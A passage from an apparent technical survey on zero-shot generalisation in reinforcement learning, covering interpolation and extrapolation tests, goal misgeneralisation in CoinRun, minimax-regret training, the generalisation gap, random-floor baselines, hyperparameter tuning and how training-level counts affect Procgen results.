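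The shape of the training set matters too. The agent in this example never experiences low friction and low gravity together, so it has no evidence about how their effects combine. It could have learned something about this if both factors had varied at once, even over a narrow range.

Some factors have no order, such as a game's colour scheme, where no scheme lies between two others. An agent can meet a known scheme in a new combination with other factors, or a new scheme. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest test, followed by new combinations that involve unordered factors, then extrapolation along an ordered factor. They expect new values of an unordered factor to be hardest, because the values from training do not indicate what the new one will be like.

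These distinctions correspond to different abilities, so a robot might pass one kind of test and fail another. If a robot has learned to stack blocks, we can test it on unseen combinations by having it build new arrangements from familiar parts, or on extrapolation by having it build a taller stack than any in training.

A few benchmarks train in a single context and test in many, but they mostly change only the environment's appearance, such as the camera angle or background, so the right action stays the same. Researchers often want to know whether a robot trained in one simulator could work in real places that look different.

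### Two experiments that separate interpolation from extrapolation

Hamed and colleagues tested whether agents generalise better when they train on a range wide enough to include the test environments. They ran three standard learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks and multiplied five properties of the simulated bodies (mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and length) by random factors, where 1 is the standard value. They used five training ranges and two fixed sets of 15 test environments, one near-standard and one shifted. In the near-standard set, the factor for mass lies between 0.85 and 1.15. In the shifted set, it lies between 0.70 and 0.85 or between 1.15 and 1.30. The other four properties follow the same pattern.

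| Training condition | Factor for mass in training | Near-standard test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 only | outside, except at 1 | outside |
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 | inside | outside |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 | inside | partly inside |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 | inside | inside |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 | inside | inside |

The shifted test uses the same environments for every agent, but it measures extrapolation after narrow training and interpolation after broad training. Even so, broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training on this test. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, agents with narrow training did well on the shifted test even though all its environments lay outside their training range. On the near-standard test, narrow training often beat nominal training, but widening the range further could reduce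 the gain.

Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range makes the task harder to learn and leaves the agent with less experience of each part of the range. Their ranges let us estimate how much less. If the simulator draws the five factors independently, the chance that a broad training environment has all five in the ranges of the shifted test is

$$0.5 \times 0.467 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.667 \approx 0.03.$$

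For extensive training, the chance is about 0.002. These agents can therefore spend very little of their training in environments like those of the shifted test, even though their training range includes all of those environments. Hamed and colleagues tested only the best training run for each condition, so the results may not show how a typical run would do.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* uses separate sets of 20 contexts each for training, interpolation and extrapolation. The agents play 10 episodes in each context, and the results cover 10 training runs. In some environments, only physical quantities such as gravity and motor strength vary. In others, different contexts require incompatible actions, often because one factor reverses the controls, so the same command might push a cart left in one context and right in another.

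The experiment compares several methods on a scale where 1 is best. Domain randomisation trains one policy on all 20 training contexts without identifying the current context. It scored 0.71 when the contexts were compatible and 0.41 when they were not. The paper's own method infers the context from recent moves and uses it to generate some of the policy network's weights. It scored 0.76 with compatible contexts and 0.80 with incompatible ones.

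These scores combine all three sets of contexts. On held-out contexts, the new method scored 58.1% higher than domain randomisation on average, and 11.5% higher than a policy that received the true context as an extra input. It also beat this policy on each of the three sets. Amago, a general-purpose agent with memory, was most competitive on the training and interpolation contexts.

If the controls are sometimes reversed, a policy without memory cannot detect which way they work, so it must do badly in at least one version, even during training. The low score of 0.41 is therefore not simply a failure to extrapolate. To interpret a test score, we need to know what varies as well as whether the test values lie inside the training range.

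### Reachable and unreachable test states

A context can be new to an agent even though the agent could have visited every state in it during training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state reachable if at least one policy could encounter it in the training contexts. They apply this to environments where the observation contains everything that affects the dynamics and rewards. The context then matters only because it sets the starting state, so they call a context reachable if its starting state is reachable.

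One example is a grid world with four rooms, where the agent has to find its way to a goal. The context sets the agent's starting position and direction, the goal's location, and the doorways' positions. If a test context changes only where the agent starts, it is reachable, because the agent could have walked to that square during training. A context with a new arrangement of doorways is unreachable, because the agent cannot move doorways.

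An agent that had learned the best action in every reachable state would score perfectly on any reachable test, even if it had just stored those actions in a table. Only an unreachable test requires the agent to act well in states it could not have visited during training.

Visiting more states in training should help with reachable tests, and Weltevrede and colleagues found that it can also help with unreachable ones. They explain this with a small cross-shaped world that has the goal at its centre. In each of four training contexts, the agent starts at the tip of a different arm and the background has a different colour. Once the agent has learned the shortest routes, it always takes the same action on a given colour, such as moving down on blue. It can therefore earn full reward by responding to the colour and ignoring its position.

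The agent can also move directly from one tip to the next. If it explores the cross, it sees every starting position against every background, and the colour no longer predicts the right action. Weltevrede and colleagues tested agents on a white background that never appeared in training. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, solved the training contexts but did not reliably reach the goal on white. Agents that also explored did much better. The extra states worked like data augmentation, in which researchers add altered copies of images to a training set so that a program learns to ignore irrelevant details.

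However, exploration can make an agent's value estimates less accurate. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to their own estimate of future rewards. If the agent reaches a state by exploring but rarely tries the best action from there, its estimate of the rewards from that state may be badly wrong. In the four-room world, Weltevrede and colleagues added some random moves to the training data of DQN, an algorithm that learns such values. Test performance rose slightly and training performance hardly changed, but the average error in the estimated values increased.

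The Explore-Go method is meant to provide more states without this loss of accuracy. At the start of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps, then tries to solve the task from the state it has reached. The main agent learns only from this second part, where it follows its own policy to the end and so gets better value estimates.

The agents trained on 200 contexts in the four-room world and were tested on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO, even though its exploration steps counted towards the total training steps. A rival method that explores throughout training visited more of the environment than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and generalised less well. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not fully separate the effects of coverage and value accuracy. Most of their tasks also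 involve reaching a particular state, so it is less clear whether Explore-Go would help with other kinds of task.

### When training does not determine the goal

In the cross-shaped world, the agent could learn through exploration that colour was irrelevant, but exploration cannot always provide the missing information. In CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the far right end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore lead to the same behaviour. The agent cannot move the coin, so it cannot find out which of the two earns the reward.

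Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An ordinary test on unseen CoinRun levels would not reveal it, because the coin is at the end of those levels too.

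We can state the problem in terms of returns. Let $\mathcal{R}_{coin}$ be the return if the coin earns the reward, and $\mathcal{R}_{end}$ the return if the end of the level does. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{coin}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c) = \mathcal{R}_{end}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c) \quad \text{for all } c \in C_{train}.$$

An algorithm that receives only the training returns cannot distinguish the two goals, however long it runs. Whether the agent learns to seek the coin depends on other factors, such as which behaviour is easier for the network to learn. Arguably, the agent generalised correctly to the wrong reward function. This counts as a failure only because the designers wanted it to seek the coin, and their training levels did not specify that goal.

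The obvious remedy is to train on some levels with the coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that even a small percentage of such levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin. But if these levels are very rare, missing the coin in them barely lowers the average return. Suppose the coin is displaced in one level in 1,000, and an agent earns 1 for getting it. A policy that always gets the coin earns 1 on average, while one that always runs to the end and misses every displaced coin earns 0.999. Training could easily stop before it removes a difference this small.

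Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a different training objective for such cases. The regret of a policy in a context is the return it loses compared with the best policy for that context:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} \mathcal{R}(\pi', \mathcal{M}_c) - \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c).$$

Minimax regret training is meant to find the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. In our example, the policy that runs to the end has a regret of 1 on the rare level, while the policy that gets the coin has a regret of 0 on every level. The coin policy therefore has the smaller largest regret, however seldom the rare level occurs.

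Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to maximising the average return, but not when it comes close to minimising the largest regret. In their grid-world experiments, domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods that chose training levels with high regret were more robust, although they did not always find the minimax-regret policy. These methods need control over which levels to sample, and at least one available level that separates the two goals. If the coin is at the end of every level, a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end both have zero regret, so minimising the largest regret does not help.

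### Why generalisation needs assumptions

CoinRun is one case of a general problem. Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B in a held-out context. In one possible world, A earns 1 and B earns 0. In another, the rewards are reversed. The training contexts are identical in both worlds, so a learning algorithm has the same information in each and produces the same policy. If that policy chooses A with probability $q$, it earns $q$ in the first world and $1 - q$ in the second. The average is

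$$\frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every learning algorithm. A change to the algorithm that raises its score in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other.

Kirk and colleagues similarly object when researchers try to improve "generalisation" without specifying which kind. They expect something like the no-free-lunch theorem from optimisation theory to apply. Under that theorem, no algorithm outperforms the others on average across all possible problems. They think a method that helps with some transfer problems may hurt performance on others.

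The argument assumes that both worlds are equally plausible, which is rarely true. If A was the right action in every similar training context, most people would expect it to be right again. A useful method builds in an assumption of this kind, and we can judge whether it suits the problem. Data augmentation, for example, assumes that the right action stays the same when we crop or recolour an image. This is sensible for a robot avoiding walls, but not for one sorting objects by colour.

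The most common assumption is that the training and test contexts come from the same distribution, as in supervised learning. Procgen satisfies this assumption because its training levels come from a random sample of seeds. The assumption rules out a test that puts the coin somewhere new, unless such levels could also have appeared in training. Training an agent in a simulator and then using it in the real world breaks the assumption.

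Other assumptions concern the structure of the environments. In a block MDP, many different observations come from a small set of underlying states, and each observation belongs to only one of them. A room with a new carpet may look different, but if the underlying state is the same, the same action is right. Kirk and colleagues describe a method that uses this structure to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, which improved generalisation when only the irrelevant features changed. Even under this assumption, the agent has to learn which state a new image belongs to.

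A factored MDP divides the state into parts that each depend on only a few others. If the position of a robot's arm does not depend on the colour of the table, the agent can learn about the two separately and handle combinations it has never seen. The friction and gravity example would be easier if we knew how the two effects combine, since the agent could then learn each effect from a separate set of training environments.

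Kirk and colleagues note that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated when they design benchmarks and methods. This makes it hard to tell why an agent generalised, or whether the same method would work on a different split.

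## Measuring generalisation: test return, the generalisation gap and the random floor

Once an experimenter has chosen the training and test contexts, there are several ways to turn an agent's results into a number. The simplest is the test return, $J(\pi)$, which is the average return on the test contexts. Many papers also report the generalisation gap, the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts. In the notation of Kirk and colleagues, the gap is

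$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{train}}) - J(\pi).$$

A large positive gap means that the agent does much worse on the test contexts than in training.

In the four-door game with door 4 held out of training, the policy that opens doors 1, 2 and 3 equally often earns 1/3 in training. Its generalisation gap is $1/3 - 0 = 1/3$ if the test contains only door 4, and $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$ if the test includes all four doors.

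The second gap is smaller only because three quarters of that test consists of training contexts. Suppose the test covers the whole collection and the training contexts make up a share $Z$ of it. If $R_{train}$ is the average return on the training contexts and $R_{new}$ the average on all others, the gap is

$$R_{train} - \big[Z R_{train} + (1 - Z) R_{new}\big] = (1 - Z)(R_{train} - R_{new}).$$

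For the door policy, this gives $1/4 \times 1/3 = 1/12$. In Procgen, $Z$ is close to 0, so the gap is almost exactly $R_{train} - R_{new}$.

### Why test return comes first

A policy that opens one of the four doors at random has an expected return of 1/4 in every context. Its generalisation gap is therefore zero for any choice of training and test contexts, even though it has learned nothing. A small gap is a good sign only if the agent also does well in training.

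The gap is also misleading when the test instances are easier or harder than the training instances. If they are easier, an agent may handle new instances less skilfully and still score as well as it did in training. If they are harder, even an agent that generalises perfectly will have a positive gap.

For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend judging algorithms mainly by test return, on benchmarks that each represent a specific kind of problem. They suggest using the generalisation gap as extra information, for example to choose between two algorithms with very similar test returns.

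Some researchers use test return alone. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict from an agent's weights how well the agent would generalise. They measured generalisation as the agent's average reward in environments it had never seen (1,000 for MiniGrid agents and 500 for CoinRun agents). The generalisation gap would have been a poor target, because an agent that had learned nothing could have a gap of zero.

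The generalisation gap may still help us choose between algorithms. Suppose algorithm A earns 10 in training and 7 in testing, while algorithm B earns 6.5 and 6. If the test environments resemble the ones where we will use the agent, A is the better choice. But most benchmark tasks, such as Procgen's games, are very different from the intended applications. Kirk and colleagues suggest that we might then prefer B, because its performance is less likely to fall far below its training score. This assumes that an algorithm with a small gap on a benchmark will also have a small gap elsewhere, which would need testing.

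The gap can also help researchers develop methods. Test return equals training return minus the gap, so we can increase test return by raising training return or shrinking the gap. A method that lowers training return and leaves test return unchanged shrinks the gap but is not useful by itself. Combined with a method that raises training return, it might improve test return, as long as the two do not interfere with each other.

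### The random floor

We can test whether an agent has learned anything that helps in new environments by comparing it with a policy that has learned nothing. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends measuring a random floor, the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels and under the same test procedure as the agent. This takes only minutes. Researchers have long rescaled game scores against a random policy, but they usually use published constants for its score. Measuring the floor on both the training and the test levels gives a reference point for both the training return and the test return.

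Keshari trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Each game had six training runs, three with each of two network designs. The final agent from each run played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on the held-out levels.

The policy gives a probability to each of 15 controller actions. During a test, the evaluator can either sample each action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. The table shows average returns on held-out levels under both rules, and the generalisation gap when actions are sampled.

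| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable actions | Gap, sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
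| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

The generalisation gap alone doesn't show how agents compare with random play. Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but with sampled actions, the Miner agents earned five times the random floor on new levels, while the Heist agents did no better than random play.

### Sampled and most probable actions

With the same network weights and on the same levels, the Miner agents earned 5.93 when they sampled actions but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. The second score was below the random floor of 1.17 in all six runs. In FruitBot, however, taking the most probable action gave the higher return in every run, so we cannot convert one kind of score into the other with a fixed correction.

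An agent that always takes the action it rates highest can do worse than one that acts at random, possibly because it gets stuck. If the most probable action is to walk into a wall, the screen stays the same, and an agent without memory will walk into the wall again at the next step. An agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else.

Another possibility is that several actions have the same effect and split the probability between them. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the agent left. If each has probability 0.2 and moving up has probability 0.25, the agent moves left 60% of the time when it samples, but its most probable action is to move up. To test this explanation, Keshari added together the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable. The return in Miner did not improve (0.47), which suggests that split probabilities were not the main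 problem. The test is not conclusive, because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

Keshari also examined the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods. Nine of the eleven do not explicitly choose between the two rules in their evaluation code. Six of the eleven report the test return as a running average collected during training, which combines returns from several versions of the agent. The twelfth trains on the full set of levels and has no held-out test.

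The audit does not show that any published result is wrong. Sampling tests the policy that the algorithm trained, and every project treats its training and test levels the same way. But a researcher who repeats one of these experiments and always takes the most probable action could get a very different score without knowing why.

### A larger gap with the same test return

An agent in Heist earns 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so a return of 2.88 means the agents completed about 29% of the held-out levels, compared with about 32% for random play. Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps.

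| Heist, sampled actions | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

After the longer run, the agents were much better at their training levels but still no better than chance on new ones. When the test return is at the floor, the gap mostly measures how much the agent has learned about its training levels.

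This can distort comparisons between methods. After 25 million steps, one network design had a gap of 3.41 and the other 4.47, a statistically clear difference. About a third of that difference came from the first design's lower *training* return. On held-out levels, the first design's return was 3.34 and the second's was 2.67, both close to the floor. A paper that reported only the gaps could present the first design as the better generaliser without showing any of this.

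The random policy itself has a gap of 0.39 in Heist, so the training levels may be slightly easier, although a difference this small could be chance. We can allow for it by subtracting the floor from each return. At 8 million steps, this gives

$$(4.42 - 3.54) - (2.88 - 3.15) = 1.15,$$

compared with an uncorrected gap of 1.54. The correction is only rough, because levels that are easy for a random policy are not necessarily easy for a skilled one.

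Keshari is an independent researcher working alone, and six runs per game were too few to tell whether the BigFish and BossFight agents scored above the random floor. The main budget of 8 million steps is less than a third of Procgen's usual 25 million. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which cut the number of policy updates from about 1,953 to 381, so we can't attribute the changes in Heist to the extra steps alone. However, the poor test return in Heist does not seem peculiar to these agents. In the original Procgen experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, the test return for Heist ended at about 2, as far as we can read from their graph.

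The random floor is also easy to beat. Cobbe and colleagues scored their agents against a stricter reference, a policy trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, they set this reference at 5, compared with 3.28 for random play and 5.72 for Keshari's agents. An agent can therefore achieve much of the improvement over random play in CoinRun without seeing the level.

### Tuning on the test contexts

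Experimenters usually choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training such as the learning rate, by trying several values and keeping the best. If they compare the values on the test contexts and then report the best score, that score will tend to be too high.

Suppose two settings are equally good, with a true return of 5, but luck makes each measured return either 4 or 6 with equal probability. At least one of them will measure 6 in three cases out of four, so the average winning score is

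$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 = 5.5.$$

On fresh contexts, the winner would earn 5 on average.

The remedy is to use a third set of contexts, $C_{val}$, for validation. The experimenter picks the hyperparameters $\lambda$ that do best on these contexts and uses the test contexts only for the final score:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \mathbf{R}(\pi_\lambda, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{val}}), \qquad \text{reported score} = \mathbf{R}(\pi_{\lambda^*}, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}}).$$

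The definition of zero-shot transfer allows only experience from the training contexts, so strictly, the validation contexts must come from them too. With 200 Procgen levels, one could train on 160 and validate on 40. This matters especially in extrapolation tests. If a robot trains on normal roads and the experimenter picks the settings that work best on ice, the test on ice no longer shows how the method copes with an unforeseen change.

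In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much worse tuned hyperparameter settings can perform on new random seeds than on the seeds used for tuning. The seeds also control randomness in training, such as the network's starting weights. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and lower scores are better, one tuning program found settings that scored 70.6 on the tuning seed but 341.3 on new seeds. On Procgen's BigFish, another program chose settings that did about five times worse on the test seeds.

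Tuning on three seeds often gave better settings than tuning on one, but with more than three the search became harder and the results generally got worse. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, separate sets of environment variations where these exist, and the same tuning budget for every method compared. A new method will look better than it is if it is scored on the seeds used for tuning while the other methods are scored on new ones.

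Evidence from supervised learning suggests that tuning on test data can be fairly harmless. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and compared the settings that did best on validation data with those that did best on test data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, tuning on the test data raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and in almost half of the runs it made no difference. The ranking of the eight networks stayed the same.

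It is unclear whether this holds in reinforcement learning, where results often vary more from run to run. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test data from the same pool, so the experiment did not cover extrapolation. They tried only 30 random settings per run, and a longer search could overfit more. The rankings were also stable only because every network had the same advantage. A method tuned on test data would still have an unfair lead over one tuned on validation data.

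### Too few runs

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different agents, even with identical hyperparameters. Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ agents and tests each for $m$ episodes. If $\sigma_{run}^2$ is the variance between agents and $\sigma_{ep}^2$ the variance between episodes of one agent, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{ep}^2}{nm}.$$

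Longer tests reduce only the second term. Even a million episodes with one agent would not show how the algorithm usually performs.

In Keshari's experiment, all six BigFish agents scored above the random floor, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for testing eight games. The two network designs also differed widely, averaging 1.22 and 4.42, with an overall average of 2.82.

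Test results also depend on which levels are chosen. Procgen picks a different subset of levels at each evaluation unless the experimenter fixes the seed. When Keshari compared the test returns of the two Heist designs on three such subsets, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The same agents could therefore show a significant difference on one subset but not on another.

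Too few runs can also lead to a poor choice of hyperparameters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose hyperparameters on two environments and then compared algorithms on six. The conclusions varied widely even with 100 seeds for each choice, and varied more with three seeds.

### Averages and worst cases

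An average can hide contexts where a policy always fails, so we can also score each policy on its worst contexts. A policy that earns 1 in half of the contexts and 0 in the rest averages 1/2 but scores 0 on its worst half, while one that earns 1/2 everywhere scores 1/2 on both measures.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, built a test on this idea. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels, let the agent play each one ten times, and report its average success rate on its worst $\alpha\%$ of levels. Setting $\alpha = 100$ gives the ordinary average, and smaller values focus on the levels where the agent does worst.

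The agent plays the selected levels again, and the score is calculated from the new results. Some levels will be among the worst only because the agent was unlucky there, so the original results would make it look weaker than it is. In hyperparameter tuning, the same selection effect makes the chosen configuration look better than it is.

In a simulated robot navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that several training methods had similar average success rates, but their own method was clearly better on the worst levels. Their method trains agents mainly on levels they solve sometimes but not always. In MiniGrid, most methods did about equally well on a set of hand-designed test levels, but the new method again did better on the worst-case test.

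Each agent faces its own worst levels in this test, so two agents' scores may come from different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore compared how often two methods solved each individual level. The worst levels still come from the same generator as the rest, so a good worst-case score does not show that an agent can extrapolate.

A stricter option is to report only the lowest score. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) runs each policy on $N$ random seeds and keeps the minimum. This stops one lucky level from inflating the score. It also saves time, because the search can reject a policy as soon as one result falls below the best minimum so far.

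The minimum score depends heavily on the number of levels tested. If a policy succeeds on 99% of levels, the chance that it succeeds on every level in a random sample is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ for ten levels and $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ for a hundred. Two minimum scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same number of levels. The levels must also be solvable, since a single impossible one would give every policy the lowest score.

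### What a report of a result must state

A paper should state which policy the researchers tested, on which contexts, and what a policy without skill would have scored. Papers that compare algorithms should also give each one's tuning budget, and researchers should choose their statistical tests before seeing the results. The table shows the main details for the Miner result.

| What to state | Keshari's Miner result |
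|---|---|
| Training contexts | 200 levels, easy setting |
| Test contexts | 100 held-out levels from the same generator |
| Source of the hyperparameters | a public code library, with the same values for all games |
| Training budget | 8 million steps, 16 parallel copies of the game |
| Version of the agent | the final one from each run |
| Action rule | sampled |
| Number of runs and episodes | 6 runs, 384 test episodes each |
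| Test return | 5.93, with a standard error of 0.30 across runs |
| Training return | 7.48 |
| Generalisation gap | 1.55 |
| Random floor | 1.24 on training levels, 1.17 on test levels |
| Summary over contexts | average only, no worst-case score |

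## Training budgets: steps, episodes and the number of training environments

Without a training budget, we could not compare two algorithms fairly, since one might score higher only because somebody ran it for longer.

The budget also helps to explain a low test score. An agent that has trained too little underfits and does badly in both its training environments and new ones, whereas one that has overfitted to its training contexts has a high training return and a large generalisation gap.

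In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) report scores for PPO agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 Procgen levels. In Leaper, the agents scored 5.5 out of 10 on the training levels and 4.9 on new levels. In Maze, they scored 9.1 and 5.6. PPG, an extension of PPO, scored 9.3 and 8.5 in Leaper with the same number of steps and levels, so an agent can learn the game within that budget. The Maze agents had little left to gain on their training levels, so more training on the same mazes was unlikely to improve their scores on new ones.

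### Steps, episodes and contexts

The definition of zero-shot transfer sets the number of steps, $N_s$, and episodes, $N_e$, directly. The number of distinct contexts comes from the choice of $C_{train}$, and it can change the result even when $N_s$ stays the same. With 25 million steps divided equally,

$$\frac{25{,}000{,}000}{200} = 125{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{25{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = 2{,}500$$

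are the steps per level for 200 and for 10,000 levels. In CoinRun, a skilled agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At 250 steps per episode, the agent would play each of the 200 levels 500 times, but each of the 10,000 levels only ten times.

Each episode has one context, so an agent trained for $N_e$ episodes can meet at most $N_e$ contexts. Procgen sets no limit on episodes, and restarting a simulated game takes almost no time or computation. A limit would matter for a robot that somebody has to put back in place after every attempt.

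Researchers call an algorithm sample-efficient if it learns a lot from few steps. Kirk and colleagues use the term "context efficiency" when the number of contexts is restricted instead, and they list it among the areas that need more work. Which kind of efficiency matters more depends on whether extra steps or new contexts are harder to get. For example, the developers of a household robot could run their simulator for another billion steps over a weekend, but they might have to scan a real house for every new context.

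### How many levels CoinRun agents need

Cobbe and colleagues measured context efficiency in CoinRun by varying the number of training levels while training every agent with PPO for a fixed 256 million steps. They used eight training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus an unbounded set that supplied a new random level in every episode. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes.

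They also compared a small network of three convolutional layers with a deeper one, called IMPALA after the system it came from. The coin is the only reward, so the scores measure the percentage of levels the agent completes.

| Training levels | Steps per level | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,560,000 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
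| 500 | 512,000 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 256,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 64,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 32,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | about 128 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Test scores rose with each increase in the number of training levels, even though agents had less practice on each level. Agents trained on the unbounded set saw about 2 million different levels, usually once each, and had the highest test scores.

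After training on 100 levels, the two networks did equally well on new levels. From 500 levels upward, IMPALA reached a given success rate with far fewer training levels than the small network. It completed 84.8% of new levels after training on 1,000, while the small network needed 8,000 to reach 84.0%.

In the table, the small network's gap shrank from 33 points to less than 2, but at 16,000 levels the network still failed on about one new level in eight. It failed almost as often on its training levels, so the main problem was now underfitting rather than overfitting. IMPALA did much better with the same levels and steps.

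Cobbe and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant where the agent must explore a larger level and collect several coins. After 2 billion steps, agents with 100 training levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents with 25,600 levels scored 12.2 on both, which closed the gap but was still well below the score of about 20 that an agent with unrestricted levels reached after roughly 6 billion steps.

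In this game, adding levels eventually raised the training score too, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with the unbounded set. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score. The researchers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills the agent learns on some levels help it on others.

The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a third test, agents moved through mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares and saw only the 9 × 9 area around them. Agents trained on 8,000 mazes solved 98.5% of the training mazes and 83.3% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. A training set of 1,000 was almost enough for Zhang and colleagues' much simpler mazes.

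### The same experiment on Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues later repeated the experiment on all 16 Procgen games, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score again rose once the training set passed a certain size.

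One training run took about 24 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). With four runs per game, each size of training set therefore cost

$$24 \times 16 \times 4 = 1{,}536 \text{ GPU-hours.}$$

Few groups could repeat that for every new algorithm, so the benchmark recommends a single training set size. The researchers chose 500 levels for the hard setting because generalisation starts to appear at around that number. The CoinRun table shows how quickly the two networks improve with more levels, but a score at one size can't show this.

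Another of their experiments shows that the number of available levels can differ from the number the agent experiences. The agent played a fixed sequence of levels, moving on when it completed one and returning to the start when it failed. The sequence had no end, but describing the training set as unlimited would be very misleading, because agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. They became competent at the early levels, but when the levels came in random order, they had learned almost nothing useful.

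### Recent work on scaling the number of environments

The number of training environments can also affect comparisons between methods in robot control. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trains one policy to control robots with different bodies, so the body is the context. It compares training sets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 robots. R-MoMo, a new method with memory, beat the older ModuMorph on unseen robots, and its lead grew with the number of training robots, most clearly on sloping ground. A comparison with only 25 robots would therefore have understated the difference.

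Test scores depend on more than the number of training contexts. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) kept 200 training levels but gave the agents sharper images than the usual 64 × 64 pixels. Training scores were already close to their maximum. Test scores rose substantially with a network called Impoola, but with the standard IMPALA network they first fell and then improved only slightly. An agent can evidently learn more from the same 200 levels if the image keeps more detail and the network can use it.

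Several groups have also increased the number of training environments for language models, where an "environment" is usually a whole type of problem or a software system with its own tools, and so can contain many contexts. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on collections of different sizes under the same setup, and every model did better on 50 held-out environments when trained on larger collections. Since one environment can already generate unlimited problems, the paper concludes that more data is not enough without more kinds of environment. It cites the Procgen experiments as a precedent.

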